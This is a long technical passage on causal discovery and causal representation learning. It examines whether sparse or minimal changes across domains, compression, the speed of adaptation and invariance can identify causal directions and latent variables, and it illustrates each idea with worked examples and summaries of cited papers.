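In the example of the ball on a table, suppose that the left-right position z₁ and the front-back position z₂ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The ball's position can also be described by the sum s = z₁ + z₂ and the difference d = z₁ − z₂, which are independent of each other too. If someone moves the table 10 cm to the right in a new domain, only z₁ changes in the first description, but both s and d increase by 10 cm in the second. If the table instead moves 10 cm to the right and 10 cm back, z₁ and z₂ both change, but s increases by 20 cm and d stays the same. Neither description is more correct mathematically, and the count of changes is lower for whichever one has a coordinate that lines up with the movement.

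Bengio and colleagues study the same problem by rotating a cause and its effect. At 45 degrees, the new variables are the sum and difference of the old ones, up to scale, and a model with the arrow in one direction no longer has an advantage over the other. They do not expect sparse changes in raw data either. Dimming the lamp alters one mechanism but changes every pixel.

This dependence on the choice of variables also makes sparsity useful. If changes are sparse only in the right variables, a learner can search for an encoder that makes the changes sparse. Bengio and colleagues tried this on two variables, using an encoder with one adjustable parameter, a rotation angle. The encoder settled on one of the two angles that recover the original variables. This is encouraging, but the problem was far simpler than recovering variables from photographs.

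The search finds variables that align with the changes in the training domains, which may not be the variables a user wants. If the table had always moved diagonally, s and d would give the lower count, but they would be the wrong variables for someone who later pushed the table straight to the right.

The number of mechanisms that change also depends on the model's level of detail. If we treat the whole scene as a single variable, at most one mechanism can change. Adding variables can also remove changes. For example, if we include the country as a cause of altitude, P(altitude | country) is the same in all the data, and only the mix of countries differs. Perry and colleagues describe a range from the microscopic laws of physics, where no mechanism shifts, to heavily simplified models, where all of them shift because so many causes are missing. They expect sparse shifts somewhere in between.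 The hypothesis is therefore testable only once someone has specified the variables and the domains.

### The argument from short descriptions

Another argument for minimal change is that it allows shorter descriptions, because a mechanism shared by several domains needs to be encoded only once. Suppose that 20 domains differ only in their share of high stations. The causal factorisation needs 20 values of P(high) and two shared conditional probabilities, or 22 numbers. The reverse factorisation needs three numbers for each domain, or 60. Both describe the same distributions, so they fit the data equally well.

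*Discovering Invariant and Changing Mechanisms from Data* (Mameche, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2022) bases a practical method on this idea, using the minimum description length principle. The method identifies variables as causes if the functions linking them to their effect have short descriptions in all domains. These functions may differ between domains.

Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) analyse the saving more formally in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*. They too choose the model with the shortest total description, but they restrict the programs that may describe the model, which gives a computable upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity.

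One of their experiments has ten domains and 18 candidate mechanisms for the cause. Naming a mechanism separately for each domain takes 10 × log₂ 18, or about 42 bits. The alternative is to choose k mechanisms first and then assign them to the domains, which takes

log₂ k + log₂(ways to choose k of the 18) + log₂(ways to assign all k to the ten domains)

bits. This comes to about 18 bits for two distinct mechanisms, 33 for four and 43 for seven. Sharing therefore saves a lot when there are few distinct mechanisms, and nothing when there are seven.

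The shortest total description also depends on how well the model fits the data. In simulations with only ten observations per domain, choosing the model by fit alone tended to select the true number of mechanisms or more, while minimising total length favoured simpler models. When the true number was seven, adding data led the length-based method to use more mechanisms. In a separate experiment with five domains, it selected fewer mechanisms than had generated the data.

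When data are limited, the argument justifies treating two domains as sharing a mechanism until the evidence for a difference outweighs the added length of describing another mechanism. It does not show that few mechanisms changed. A short description may treat different mechanisms as the same because ten observations are too few to tell them apart.

The result also depends on the coding scheme. Liang and colleagues describe a scheme that stores every joint distribution as a table of the same length. Sharing mechanisms doesn't shorten the description under this scheme, so the shortest description is the one with the best fit. To prefer shared mechanisms, one has to start with a code in which sharing shortens the description.

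Compression also does not make more identifiable when data are unlimited. In the example with 20 domains, the causal version stays 38 numbers shorter, but this saving becomes negligible relative to the length of the data. Liang and colleagues conclude that their criterion then reduces to fit, which cannot distinguish models that imply the same distributions. The causal direction is identifiable only under an assumption about how the domains differ. Liang and colleagues therefore define "algorithmic causality" as a property of the program that the criterion selects, not of the data distribution, and do not offer it as a substitute for evidence from controlled experiments.

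## Do changes across domains reveal causal direction when the variables are observed?

Causal direction is easier to find when the variables are measured, because a researcher can then estimate any conditional distribution in each domain and check whether it changed. A researcher with only photographs has to find the variables first. Even with measured variables, a single dataset usually cannot determine every causal direction. Suppose altitude affects temperature and temperature affects snow depth. Altitude and snow depth are then independent given temperature, but the same would be true if both arrows were reversed, or if temperature caused both of the others. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. They link the same pairs of variables, but their arrows can point in different directions.

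### Counting the conditionals that change

Perry and colleagues choose between these graphs with the Mechanism Shift Score. Each candidate graph G gives every variable Xⱼ a set of supposed direct causes, Paⱼ, and therefore a conditional distribution P(Xⱼ | Paⱼ). For every variable and every pair of domains, one tests whether this distribution differs between the two domains. The score is the total number of differences, and the method selects the graph with the lowest score:

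MSS(G) = number of cases (j, e, e′) in which Pᵉ(Xⱼ | Paⱼ) ≠ Pᵉ′(Xⱼ | Paⱼ)

In the snow example, with altitude A, temperature T, snow depth S and two domains, the scores are:

| True mechanisms that change | A → T → S (true) | A ← T → S | A ← T ← S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Temperature only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Snow only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The true graph never has a higher score than the other candidate graphs, because when a variable's true mechanism changes, its conditional distribution also changes in every other graph, whichever variables that graph treats as its causes. But other graphs can have the same score as the true one. When only the snow mechanism changes, the score shows that temperature causes snow but doesn't determine the direction of the arrow between altitude and temperature. When all three mechanisms change, the score doesn't determine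 the direction of any arrow.

Ties become unlikely as the number of domains grows. Suppose that every mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between two domains, and that the equivalence class contains M graphs. With n domains, the probability that the true graph is the only one with the lowest score is then at least

1 − M × (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋

The term ρ(1 − ρ) appears because the score depends on one mechanism changing while a neighbouring one stays the same. For the three graphs above and ρ = 0.5, 20 domains guarantee a probability of at least 83%. For ρ = 0.1 or ρ = 0.9, it takes about 60 domains to guarantee roughly the same probability. Very sparse changes are therefore as unhelpful as very dense ones, even though the method's justification is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

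Domains have to be compared in pairs. An older approach pools the data from all domains and tests which mechanisms depend on the domain label. If each mechanism changes in at least one of ten domains, every mechanism depends on the label, so the pooled test can't orient any arrows, even though many pairs of domains differ in only one or two mechanisms.

The guarantee relies on several assumptions besides faithfulness. The mechanisms must change independently, and each variable must keep the same direct causes in every domain. Any hidden common cause must be constant within a domain, as a national policy might be, which rules out a gene that varies from person to person. The method must also start from the correct equivalence class and use reliable tests for whether two conditional distributions differ.

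Perry and colleagues first simulated the method with tests that never make mistakes. They used random graphs of six variables and five domains, with half the mechanisms shifting in each domain, and then varied these settings one at a time. With enough domains, the score recovered the whole graph, while the pooled approach recovered only the equivalence class. They also ran simulations with real statistical tests on nonlinear data, using three domains with 500 samples each. A test designed for linear relations did noticeably worse than more flexible ones.

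They also applied the score to measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. A single graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows matched the accepted network. The mismatches involved proteins that may form feedback loops, or proteins for which other methods also contradict the accepted arrows. This is encouraging, but the search started from the equivalence class of the accepted network, so the links were given and only their directions had to be inferred.

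### Using changes that are independent but not sparse

If the mechanisms of both a cause and its effect differ between every two domains, the Mechanism Shift Score is the same for either direction. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, showed that the direction can still be identified, because P(cause) and P(effect | cause) change independently of each other, whereas P(effect) and P(cause | effect) usually do not.

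For example, let Y = bX + U, where U is noise with variance 1, and suppose that both the variance of X and the slope b vary across four domains:

| Variance of X | Slope of Y on X | Variance of Y | Slope of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2 | 17 | 0.47 |

Each variance of X occurs with each forward slope, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. In the reverse direction, a domain where Y has variance 17 always has a reverse slope of 0.47. Some pairs of domains in this table differ in only one mechanism, so counting changes would work too. But if each of 100 domains had a new variance of X and a new forward slope, counting would give a tie, and the test for independence would still work.

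The full method, CD-NOD, has four steps:

1. Add the domain label to the data as an extra variable. For a time series, use the time instead.
2. Find the variables that remain dependent on the label whichever other variables one holds fixed. These are the ones with changing mechanisms.
3. Find which variables are linked, by testing whether each pair is independent given some of the other variables and, where necessary, the label.
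4. Orient the links. If only one of two linked variables has a changing mechanism, check which conditional distribution stays the same. If both do, measure the dependence between the changes for each direction and choose the direction with less.

The last comparison fails if one hidden cause drives several changes. Suppose a new economic policy affects the mechanisms behind both bank shares and property shares. The shares may then look causally linked in the pooled data when they are not. Holding the domain or time fixed removes this false link, provided the policy is a function of the domain or changes smoothly over time. If the shares really are linked, their mechanisms no longer change independently, so the changes are dependent whichever causal direction is assumed. In that case, Huang and colleagues leave the direction undetermined.

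A hidden cause that varies within each domain is also a problem, even if its own distribution never changes. Suppose an unobserved variable Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y. The estimated P(Y | X) then averages over the values of Z that tend to accompany each value of X. Those values depend on how X is generated, so a change in the mechanism of X also changes the estimated P(Y | X). Huang and colleagues show that the direction can still be found if only one of the mechanisms of X and Y changes, but finding it when both change requires further information.

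In simulations with six variables, four to six of which had changing mechanisms, CD-NOD detected the changing mechanisms with an F₁ score between 0.93 and 0.97. (F₁ combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and its maximum is 1.) It also recovered the graphs better than two methods that look for minimal changes in linear systems, which is unsurprising because most of the simulated relations were nonlinear.

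The evidence from real data is weaker because nobody knows the true graph. On daily returns of ten Hong Kong stocks from 2006 to 2010, CD-NOD found five changing mechanisms and removed five links that a method ignoring the changes had reported. Several of the estimated changes coincided with stages of the financial crisis. CD-NOD also inferred an arrow from Hang Seng Bank to HSBC. Huang and colleagues consider this consistent with HSBC's partial ownership of Hang Seng Bank, but ownership would have explained the opposite arrow at least as well.

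### Does the correct model adapt fastest?

Bengio and colleagues proposed using the speed of adaptation, instead of a count of changes, to find the direction. Two models, one for A → B and one for B → A, first learn the same distribution from plenty of data. Each then sees a few examples from a changed distribution and updates its parameters after every example. A separate number γ represents the learner's belief in A → B, with probability σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). The learner adjusts γ to reduce

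R = −log[σ(γ) L(A → B) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(B → A)]

where each L is the likelihood that a model accumulates while adapting. If the A → B model predicts the new examples better along the way, γ rises. The episodes have to be short because both models eventually fit the new distribution equally well.

The method relies on the conjecture that the correct model adapts faster because it has fewer parameters to relearn. The average update to a factor's parameters is zero if the factor has the right causes, the model has learned it correctly, and its true mechanism hasn't changed.

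Le Priol and Bengio, with other colleagues, pointed out that standard guarantees for this kind of learning do not depend on the number of parameters that need updating. After T examples, the expected error of a model that averages its parameters along the way is at most

(‖θ⁰ − θ*‖²/c + cB²) / (2√T)

where θ⁰ is the starting point, θ* the nearest parameter values that fit the new distribution, c sets the step size and B limits the size of the updates. Both models have the same B, so what distinguishes them is the distance from θ⁰ to θ*. This is only an upper bound, but in their simulations the distance did correlate with how fast the models learned.

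A small example shows why the distance depends on which variable changes. Let X be a fair coin that affects Y, with Y = 1 in 60% of cases when X = 1 and in 40% when X = 0. An intervention then makes either X or Y equal to 1 in 95% of cases. When it targets Y, it also removes the influence of X, as in Le Priol and Bengio's analysis. The table gives the sum of squared changes in log-odds, which is proportional to their squared distance:

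| Intervention | Causal model, X → Y | Reverse model, Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| On the cause X | 8.7 | 17.5 |
| On the effect Y | 17.7 | 9.0 |

When the distribution of the cause X changes, only P(X) has to change in the causal model. In the reverse model, P(X | Y) has to change for every value of the effect Y, and Bayes' rule implies that the log-odds of X shift by the same amount in each case as they do in P(X). If Y has K possible values, the squared distance between the old and new parameters is therefore at least K times larger for the reverse model.

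When the effect changes, the causal model has to move P(Y | X) to the new distribution separately for every value of X. The reverse model makes this large move only once, in P(Y). It also has to make P(X | Y) the same for all values of Y, but the cost of doing so doesn't depend on how extreme the new distribution is. In general, the causal model's squared distance minus the reverse model's is

(K − 1)(‖s* − c‖² − R²)

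where s* describes the new distribution of Y in log-probabilities, and the point c and radius R (unrelated to the c and R above) depend on the original distribution. The causal model is closer only if s* lies within R of c. Counting parameters gives the wrong answer here. The reverse model has slightly more parameters to change, but they have less far to go in total.

The simulations with K = 20 agreed with this analysis. When Le Priol and Bengio drew all the original distributions uniformly at random, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reverse model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The first gap was larger, so the causal model adapted faster on average when both kinds of change were weighted equally. But when they drew the distributions in a way designed to make cause and effect look alike before the intervention, the causal model had only a slight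 advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. For normally distributed variables, the causal model was also slightly faster after changes to the cause, and the two models were equally fast after changes to the effect.

Adaptation speed is therefore a reasonable guide to causal direction if we know that the cause changed, but in that case we usually know the direction already. It may also work on average over many interventions, depending on which variables they target and on the distributions involved.

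Two later papers are consistent with this more limited view. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute, such as sex, to the cause and the effect. If only the distribution of that attribute changes, both models must change the same factor by the same amount, so they adapt equally fast. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) found in its experiments that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other models with a modular structure. But their updates were concentrated in the modules the intervention had altered, so which modules change may be more informative than how fast the model adapts.

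### Two auxiliary domains with new noise everywhere

Another approach lets every mechanism change but restricts the form of the change. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) assumes the functions linking causes to effects are the same in all domains, while the variance of every noise term changes. One base domain and two auxiliary domains are then enough to identify the whole graph, however many variables it has. The theorem also requires normally distributed noise, no cycles, no hidden common causes and an invertible function from the noise terms to the variables.

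The proof looks at the curvature of the log-density of the data, meaning its matrix of second derivatives, at the point where every noise term equals its mean. Part of this curvature comes from the noise, and part comes from the way the functions stretch and compress the space of values. The second part is the same in every domain, so subtracting an auxiliary domain from the base domain removes it and leaves

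Dₑ = Jᵀ Ωₑ J

Here J records how each noise term depends on each observed variable, and its zeros reveal the graph. Ωₑ is a diagonal matrix that records how much the distribution of each noise term changed. With two auxiliary domains, one can compute

D₁⁻¹ D₂ = J⁻¹ (Ω₁⁻¹ Ω₂) J

Each eigenvalue of this matrix compares the two changes for one noise term. If the eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvectors determine J up to the order and scale of its rows, and the absence of cycles determines the row order.

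The theorem applies only when the eigenvalues are different, which requires the noise terms to change by different relative amounts. If the first auxiliary domain doubles the standard deviation of every noise term and the second triples it, all the eigenvalues are equal and the theorem does not apply.

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, removed the requirement that the noise be normally distributed and used slopes of the log-density instead of curvature. When X₁ causes X₂, the difference between the base domain and an auxiliary domain in the slope with respect to X₂ is the product of a factor determined by the shared function and a factor determined by the change in the noise of X₂. With two auxiliary domains, dividing one difference by the other cancels the first factor. The resulting ratio depends only on the noise of X₂, so it is independent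 of X₁. The corresponding ratio for X₁ depends on both noise terms and is not independent of X₂. This identifies X₂ as a variable with no effects. In a larger graph, one removes such a variable and repeats the procedure on the rest.

This result needs almost the opposite of what the Mechanism Shift Score needs. A mechanism consists of a function and its noise, so every mechanism changes between the base domain and each auxiliary domain, and counting changes between them gives a tie for all graphs in the equivalence class. Conversely, a domain where only one mechanism changes is ideal for Perry and colleagues but violates Montagna and Locatello's assumption that all the noise terms shift. Their theorem does not require the shifts to be independent across domains either, so one hidden cause could drive all of them:

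| How a cause and its effect change across domains | Mechanism Shift Score | Independent changes | Two auxiliary domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one mechanism changes | Direction found | Direction found | Theorem does not apply |
| Both functions change in every domain, independently | Tie | Direction found, given many domains | Theorem does not apply |
| One hidden cause shifts both noise distributions in every domain | Tie | Undetermined | Direction found, if the shifts differ enough |

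However, the restriction on form is severe. The theorem doesn't cover a case where temperature falls faster with altitude in one country than in another, because the function then differs between the countries. Perry et al. and Huang et al. both allow such changes.

Montagna's method made few errors on pairs of variables, with 2,000 observations per domain. It recovered the causal order in linear systems of up to 50 variables but scaled poorly in nonlinear ones, where the experiments stopped at five. Montagna and Locatello tested their newer method on graphs of three to 20 variables, with three domains and 3,000 observations in each. The estimated order ruled out about 10% of the true arrows for three variables and 30% for 20, compared with an average of 50% for a random order. The competing methods did no better than chance, but they were designed for a single domain. The noise in these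 simulations was normally distributed, so they did not test the main way the new theorem extends the old one.

Neither paper reports a test on real data. Montagna and Locatello cite natural experiments as motivation, including a comparison of employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and Pennsylvania, which had not. But that study had two domains instead of three, and it assumed that the causal direction ran from wages to employment.

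## Is invariance enough to find latent causal variables?

Invariance alone does not identify latent causal variables, because a model can reproduce every invariance in the data while using the wrong variables. The learner has to choose what the variables are, and many choices can fit the same data.

### Two variables that the data cannot pin down

Suppose that the ball's left-right position Z₁ and front-back position Z₂ are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

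p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the ball's distance from the centre of the table, so turning the axes makes no difference to it. A turn of 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

Ẑ₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and Ẑ₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2

which are also independent standard normal variables. A ball at (1, 1) now has coordinates (1.41, 0), and the density is the same at both points. A model that uses the new coordinates only has to turn them back before rendering the picture. It then gives every picture the same probability as the true model, so no amount of data can favour either. Ignoring signs, each new coordinate has a correlation of only about 0.71 with each old one.

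The same is true of any number of independent standard normal variables and any rotation, as Forré (2026) explains in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. Statisticians met the problem decades ago in factor analysis, where it is called "factor rotation", according to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023).

If the mixing function is linear, the problem disappears when the latent variables are independent but not normal. If both positions are uniform, for example, the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a square table. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. When Ẑ₁ is at its maximum, Ẑ₂ must then be 0. The new coordinates are therefore dependent, and a learner looking for independent variables can reject them.

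A nonlinear mixing function removes this advantage. As *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out, a function applied to each variable separately can give it any distribution, including a normal one. One can therefore make the uniform positions normal, rotate them, and make the results uniform again. This produces two independent uniform variables that each depend on both positions.

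A second domain does not necessarily help. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves that if the latent variables are normal with fixed variances and only their means change, the same rotation works in every domain. For example, if the mean moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the mean of the rotated coordinates moves to (1.41, −1.41), but the rotated coordinates remain independent with variance 1.

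Changes in variance are more informative. If the variance of Z₁ rises to 4 while that of Z₂ stays at 1, the rotated coordinates have a correlation of −0.6, and a learner that requires independence in both domains can reject them. But if both variances rise to 4, the rotated coordinates are still independent.

### An invariant mechanism with the wrong inputs

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, studied whether an invariant causal mechanism could resolve this ambiguity. In their setting, the latent variables Z cause both the data X and a target Y that the learner observes directly:

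X = g(Z), Y = f(Z) + ε

The noise ε has mean zero, and Y does not cause any of the latent variables, though they may cause one another. The domains come from hard interventions, which fix latent variables at constants but never target Y or alter g. Invariance here means that the mechanism for Y stays the same whatever values the interventions give to its causes. The learner looks for a predictor f̂ and an encoder ĝ⁻¹ that minimise the largest expected squared error across domains:

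min over f̂ and ĝ of the largest E[(Y − f̂(ĝ⁻¹(X)))²]

If Z were observed, this would determine f. In a domain that fixes Z at the value a, the expected error of a predictor f̂ is

(f(a) − f̂(a))² + Var(ε)

If f̂ is wrong at any value of Z, some domain fixes Z at that value, and the error there exceeds Var(ε). Only the true function keeps the largest error across domains down to Var(ε).

When Z is latent, the same argument determines only the prediction for each picture. Suppose a sensor under the table has an average reading of 2Z₁ + Z₂, and an encoder returns the sum S = Z₁ + Z₂ and the difference D = Z₁ − Z₂. The average reading is then 1.5S + 0.5D. The two formulas agree for every position of the ball. At (3, 1), for example, both give 7. The formula in S and D is therefore as invariant as the true one.

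The general construction takes any invertible function Ψ of the latent variables and sets

ĝ⁻¹ = Ψ ∘ g⁻¹ and f̂ = f ∘ Ψ⁻¹

where ∘ means applying the right-hand function first. The encoder applies Ψ, the predictor undoes it, and the predictions do not change. More data would not help, because the proof already allows every possible intervention and perfect optimisation.

Requiring the mechanism for Y to be linear does little to identify the latent variables. If Y = Z₁ + ε, an encoder can return Z₁ and Z₂ + Z₁², and Y is still a linear function of the first output. Bing and colleagues prove that a single linear target restricts Ψ in only one direction.

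Bing, Hochsprung and colleagues (2024) discuss possible solutions in the published version of the paper. One is to have at least as many targets as latent variables. If the targets depend linearly on the latent variables, in sufficiently different ways, the learner can recover them up to a linear mixture. Earlier work recovers each latent variable separately by also assuming that each target depends on only a few of them. Another option is to assume a linear mixing function, but this is not enough by itself, since S and D are already linear in Z₁ and Z₂. One would have to add assumptions from other theorems, and those theorems do not require invariant prediction. Bing and colleagues say of invariance in such settings that it is "not immediately clear how it helps".

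A third option is to learn only the combined function from pictures to Y, which the invariance does determine. This function is enough for predictions of Y that hold up under interventions on Z.

The impossibility result is narrow because it uses the invariance of only one mechanism and ignores how the latent variables themselves change. If an intervention fixes Z₁ at 3, then S = 3 + Z₂ and D = 3 − Z₂, so both still vary and each determines the other. A learner that expected each intervention to fix individual latent variables could therefore reject S and D, but the prediction objective does not use this information.

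### When every mechanism is modular

Requiring all the latent mechanisms to be modular is still not enough if the interventions are soft. Take the earlier temperature formula, T = 15 − 6A + U, and suppose that an encoder returns the altitude A correctly but replaces the temperature with

T̂ = T + 2A = 15 − 4A + U

If only the distribution of altitude changes, the mechanisms for T and T̂ both stay the same. If the slope of T changes from −6 to −7, the slope of T̂ changes from −4 to −5. The two representations have the same arrow and the same number of altered mechanisms in every domain, so neither modularity nor sparse mechanism shift favours the true temperature.

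Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) prove in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* that soft interventions on single variables cannot remove this kind of ambiguity. The ambiguity arises when a latent variable has a direct cause that also directly affects everything the variable affects. Temperature meets this condition trivially because it affects nothing else in the model. A hard intervention would resolve the ambiguity because fixing T would make T independent of A, while T̂ would still vary with A. *Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models* (2024) likewise notes that only some types of change in causal influences make the latent variables identifiable.

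### Few changes, but varied ones

Identifiability theorems usually require sufficient change, meaning that the parts that change must vary enough across domains to be told apart. In some theorems, this requirement conflicts with the minimal-change principle. For example, the main condition in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* is that a matrix of changes in the latent variables' parameters is invertible. A latent variable whose distribution never changes contributes a row of zeros, so the matrix is not invertible and the theorem does not apply.

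Minimal change and sufficient change do not conflict if the first limits how many parts vary and the second requires enough variety in those parts. Kong and colleagues require sufficient change only in the latent variables that change. The number of domains they need therefore grows with the number of changing variables, not the total number of latent variables, so sufficient change is easier to achieve when fewer variables change.

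A method still needs some variety, because it can recognise what stays fixed only by contrast with what varies. Suppose the ball's position Z₁ has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the lamp's brightness L, measured on a logarithmic scale. L is normal with variance 1 in two domains, with mean −1 in the first and 1 in the second. A learner looks for an output whose distribution is the same in both. Z₁ qualifies, but so does Z₁ + L², because the two distributions of L differ only in sign, which squaring removes. Only one mechanism has changed, the sparsest possible change, yet the learner can't separate position from brightness. A third domain in which L has mean 2 and variance 1 would rule out Z₁ + L², since the average of L² would rise from 2 to 5.

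Such conditions differ between theorems. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) studies domains that rescale dependent latent variables. Its worst-case condition requires five domains for two latent variables and 715 for ten, though fewer may be enough.

A common defence of these conditions is that they fail only by coincidence. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* argues that if the parameters vary randomly and independently, its condition holds with probability one. Montagna and Locatello give a similar argument for their condition on measured variables. This defence is hard to reconcile with minimal change, because such random variation would almost never leave a mechanism exactly the same across domains. The argument is more convincing when it covers only the parts that do change. Even then, a condition that holds by a tiny margin may be of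 little use with a finite sample.

Restrictions on the mixing function can make up for insufficient change. Suppose Z₁ affects only one measurement and Z₂ only another. Each of the rotated coordinates would affect both measurements, giving four connections instead of two. A learner that minimizes the number of connections would therefore choose the original variables, even with a single domain. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning*, combine this idea with changes across domains, so that missing connections reduce the number of domains needed. They acknowledge that real data usually violate sparse mixing at least in part. The lamp in the ball pictures, for example, violates it by affecting every pixel.

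### Symmetries that need not be causal

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that many identifiability theorems work by aligning the learned representation with a known symmetry of the data, which need not be causal. A symmetry here means that some property of a group of latent variables is the same in two or more datasets. The property depends on the kind of data:

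| Data | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Two views of one scene | The values of the shared latent variables |
| Domains that differ by an intervention | The joint distribution of the variables that are not downstream of it |
| A time series with actions | The rule that produces the next values of the variables the actions leave alone |
| Several prediction tasks | The latent variables that the tasks have in common |
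| Domains with labels | The error of the best predictor |

Their main theorem identifies the invariant latent variables as a block under four conditions. The learner must know which datasets share a property, and the encoder's selected outputs must preserve that property and keep all the information about the invariant latent variables. The theorem also assumes that any output which also depended on other latent variables would break the invariance. Identifying a latent variable individually requires an invariance, or a combination of several, that isolates it.

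The fourth ingredient is a form of sufficient change. This condition fails in the lamp example with two domains, because Z₁ + L² depends on the lamp and still preserves the invariance. Yao and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which the only shared property is that the first latent variable is positive. The sum of the first and second variables can also be positive, so this property cannot distinguish the first variable from the sum.

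Yao and colleagues conclude that one imperfect intervention per latent variable is enough for component-wise identifiability, even with unrestricted functions. This appears to contradict Jin and Syrgkanis, since T + 2A preserves the same invariances as T under soft interventions. The results probably differ because the fourth ingredient excludes blends like T + 2A by assumption. If so, Yao and colleagues' theorem does not show that soft interventions can rule them out.

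To test whether the invariance has to be causal, Yao and colleagues invented the "nintervention", a change that has no causal interpretation. They simulated a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ and replaced the values of Z₂ with draws from a new distribution, while Z₃ continued to depend on the old values. If the chain were altitude, temperature and snow, this would be like giving every place an unrelated temperature but leaving the snow as the original temperature had made it, which no physical intervention on temperature would do.

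They then trained an encoder to keep the distribution of two of its outputs the same before and after the change. These outputs predicted Z₁ and Z₃ with R² scores of 0.86 and 0.87, but Z₂ with only 0.07. The low score for Z₂ matters more because it suggests that little of Z₂ leaked into the two outputs. The experiment used only one small graph with linear latent mechanisms, but it shows that the method can work without a genuine intervention.

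Yao and colleagues count 30 existing results as special cases of their framework, but it does not cover theorems that rely on sparse dependencies among the latent variables or on the statistical diversity of many distributions. Both are important for the minimal-change principle, so the framework does not show that all of causal representation learning reduces to known symmetries. It also does not generally identify the changing variables. For example, an encoder could return the correct position but replace brightness with brightness minus position. If the changing variables are independent of the invariant ones and the encoder loses no information, the framework can identify them as a block too.

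### Finding the variables and finding the graph

Even if an encoder recovered altitude and temperature perfectly, we would still have to work out which causes the other, just as we would if we had measured both. Yao and colleagues therefore distinguish the assumptions needed to find the variables from those needed to find the graph. An invariance from any source may be enough to find the variables, but finding the graph requires interventions or restrictions on the causal mechanisms.

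What can be recovered also depends on the type of intervention. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) recovers both the variables and the graph from interventions, and Yao and colleagues list it among the results that use two perfect interventions on each variable. Imperfect interventions generally reveal only which variables are upstream of which, without distinguishing direct from indirect causes.

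The alternative is to restrict the form of the mechanisms. Component-wise identifiability allows an unknown invertible transformation of each variable, so the restriction has to survive such transformations. A model in which noise is simply added to a function of the causes does not, since cubing the effect destroys the addition. Yao and colleagues instead use the post-nonlinear model

Zᵢ = γᵢ(mᵢ(Paᵢ) + Uᵢ)

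where γᵢ is invertible. Cubing Zᵢ only replaces γᵢ with its cube, so the transformed variable still follows a model of this form, and existing methods for measured variables can then be used to orient the arrows.

It is also possible to recover the causal graph without recovering every latent variable. In linear systems with sufficiently varied domains, Jin and Syrgkanis recover the graph exactly, but some latent variables remain mixed with their causes. In the temperature example, the arrow from A to T̂ is correct even though T̂ is not the temperature.

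### How much of the work does modularity do?

Many of the invariances that these methods use come from modularity. If someone intervenes on temperature, modularity implies that the distribution of altitude and the mechanism for snow stay the same. An encoder can then be trained to find variables that behave this way. But the nintervention experiment shows that the encoder can use this kind of pattern in the data whatever produced it. The pattern is also not enough to identify the latent variables without sufficient change or another restriction that rules out blends of them.

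Keeping the mixing function fixed while the latent distribution changes is also a modularity assumption, because the mixing function is in effect the mechanism that produces the pictures. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), for example, assumes that all domains share the same mixing function and the same underlying causal model, apart from the mechanisms that the interventions change. If each domain could have its own arbitrary mixing function, a difference between two sets of pictures might come from the camera instead of the scene.

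The claim that modularity is needed is therefore easiest to defend for learning the causal graph and predicting the effects of new interventions. We cannot predict the effect of changing a latent variable just from knowing that an encoder's output had the same distribution in all the training domains. We must also know the causal graph, and the intervention must leave the other mechanisms unchanged.

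## How do models separate latent variables that change from those that do not?

Kong and colleagues build minimal change into a model by dividing the latent variables into two blocks. The invariant block z_c ("content") has the same distribution in every domain, while the changing block z_s ("style") may have a different distribution in each. A picture x in domain u arises in two steps:

z_s = f_u(z̃_s), then x = g(z_c, z_s)

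Here z̃_s is a generic version of the changing variables that has the same distribution in every domain, f_u adapts it to domain u, and g is the mixing function. In the ball pictures, z_c could be the ball's position and z_s the lamp's brightness. One domain might have dim lamps and another bright ones, but the ball's position would have the same distribution in both.

The earlier example of digits at different angles shows what the model forbids:

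- Only z_s may change. A domain can alter the angle of the digits but not their shapes, which is meant to stop a model from matching 1s with 9s.
- f_u acts on each changing variable separately. A domain cannot make the thickness of the strokes depend on the angle.
- f_u is monotonic, so a domain cannot scramble the order of the angles.
- g is the same everywhere, so all differences between domains have to pass through z_s. If one domain used a blurrier camera, blur would have to be one of the changing variables.

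An increasing function can turn any continuous distribution with positive density into any other by matching percentiles, so monotonicity still lets the distribution of brightness change in any way. It only determines which values correspond across domains, so that a lamp at the 80th percentile of brightness in one domain is the counterpart of a lamp at the 80th percentile in another. Kong and colleagues need this correspondence to predict labels in a new domain, but their identifiability proofs do not depend on it.

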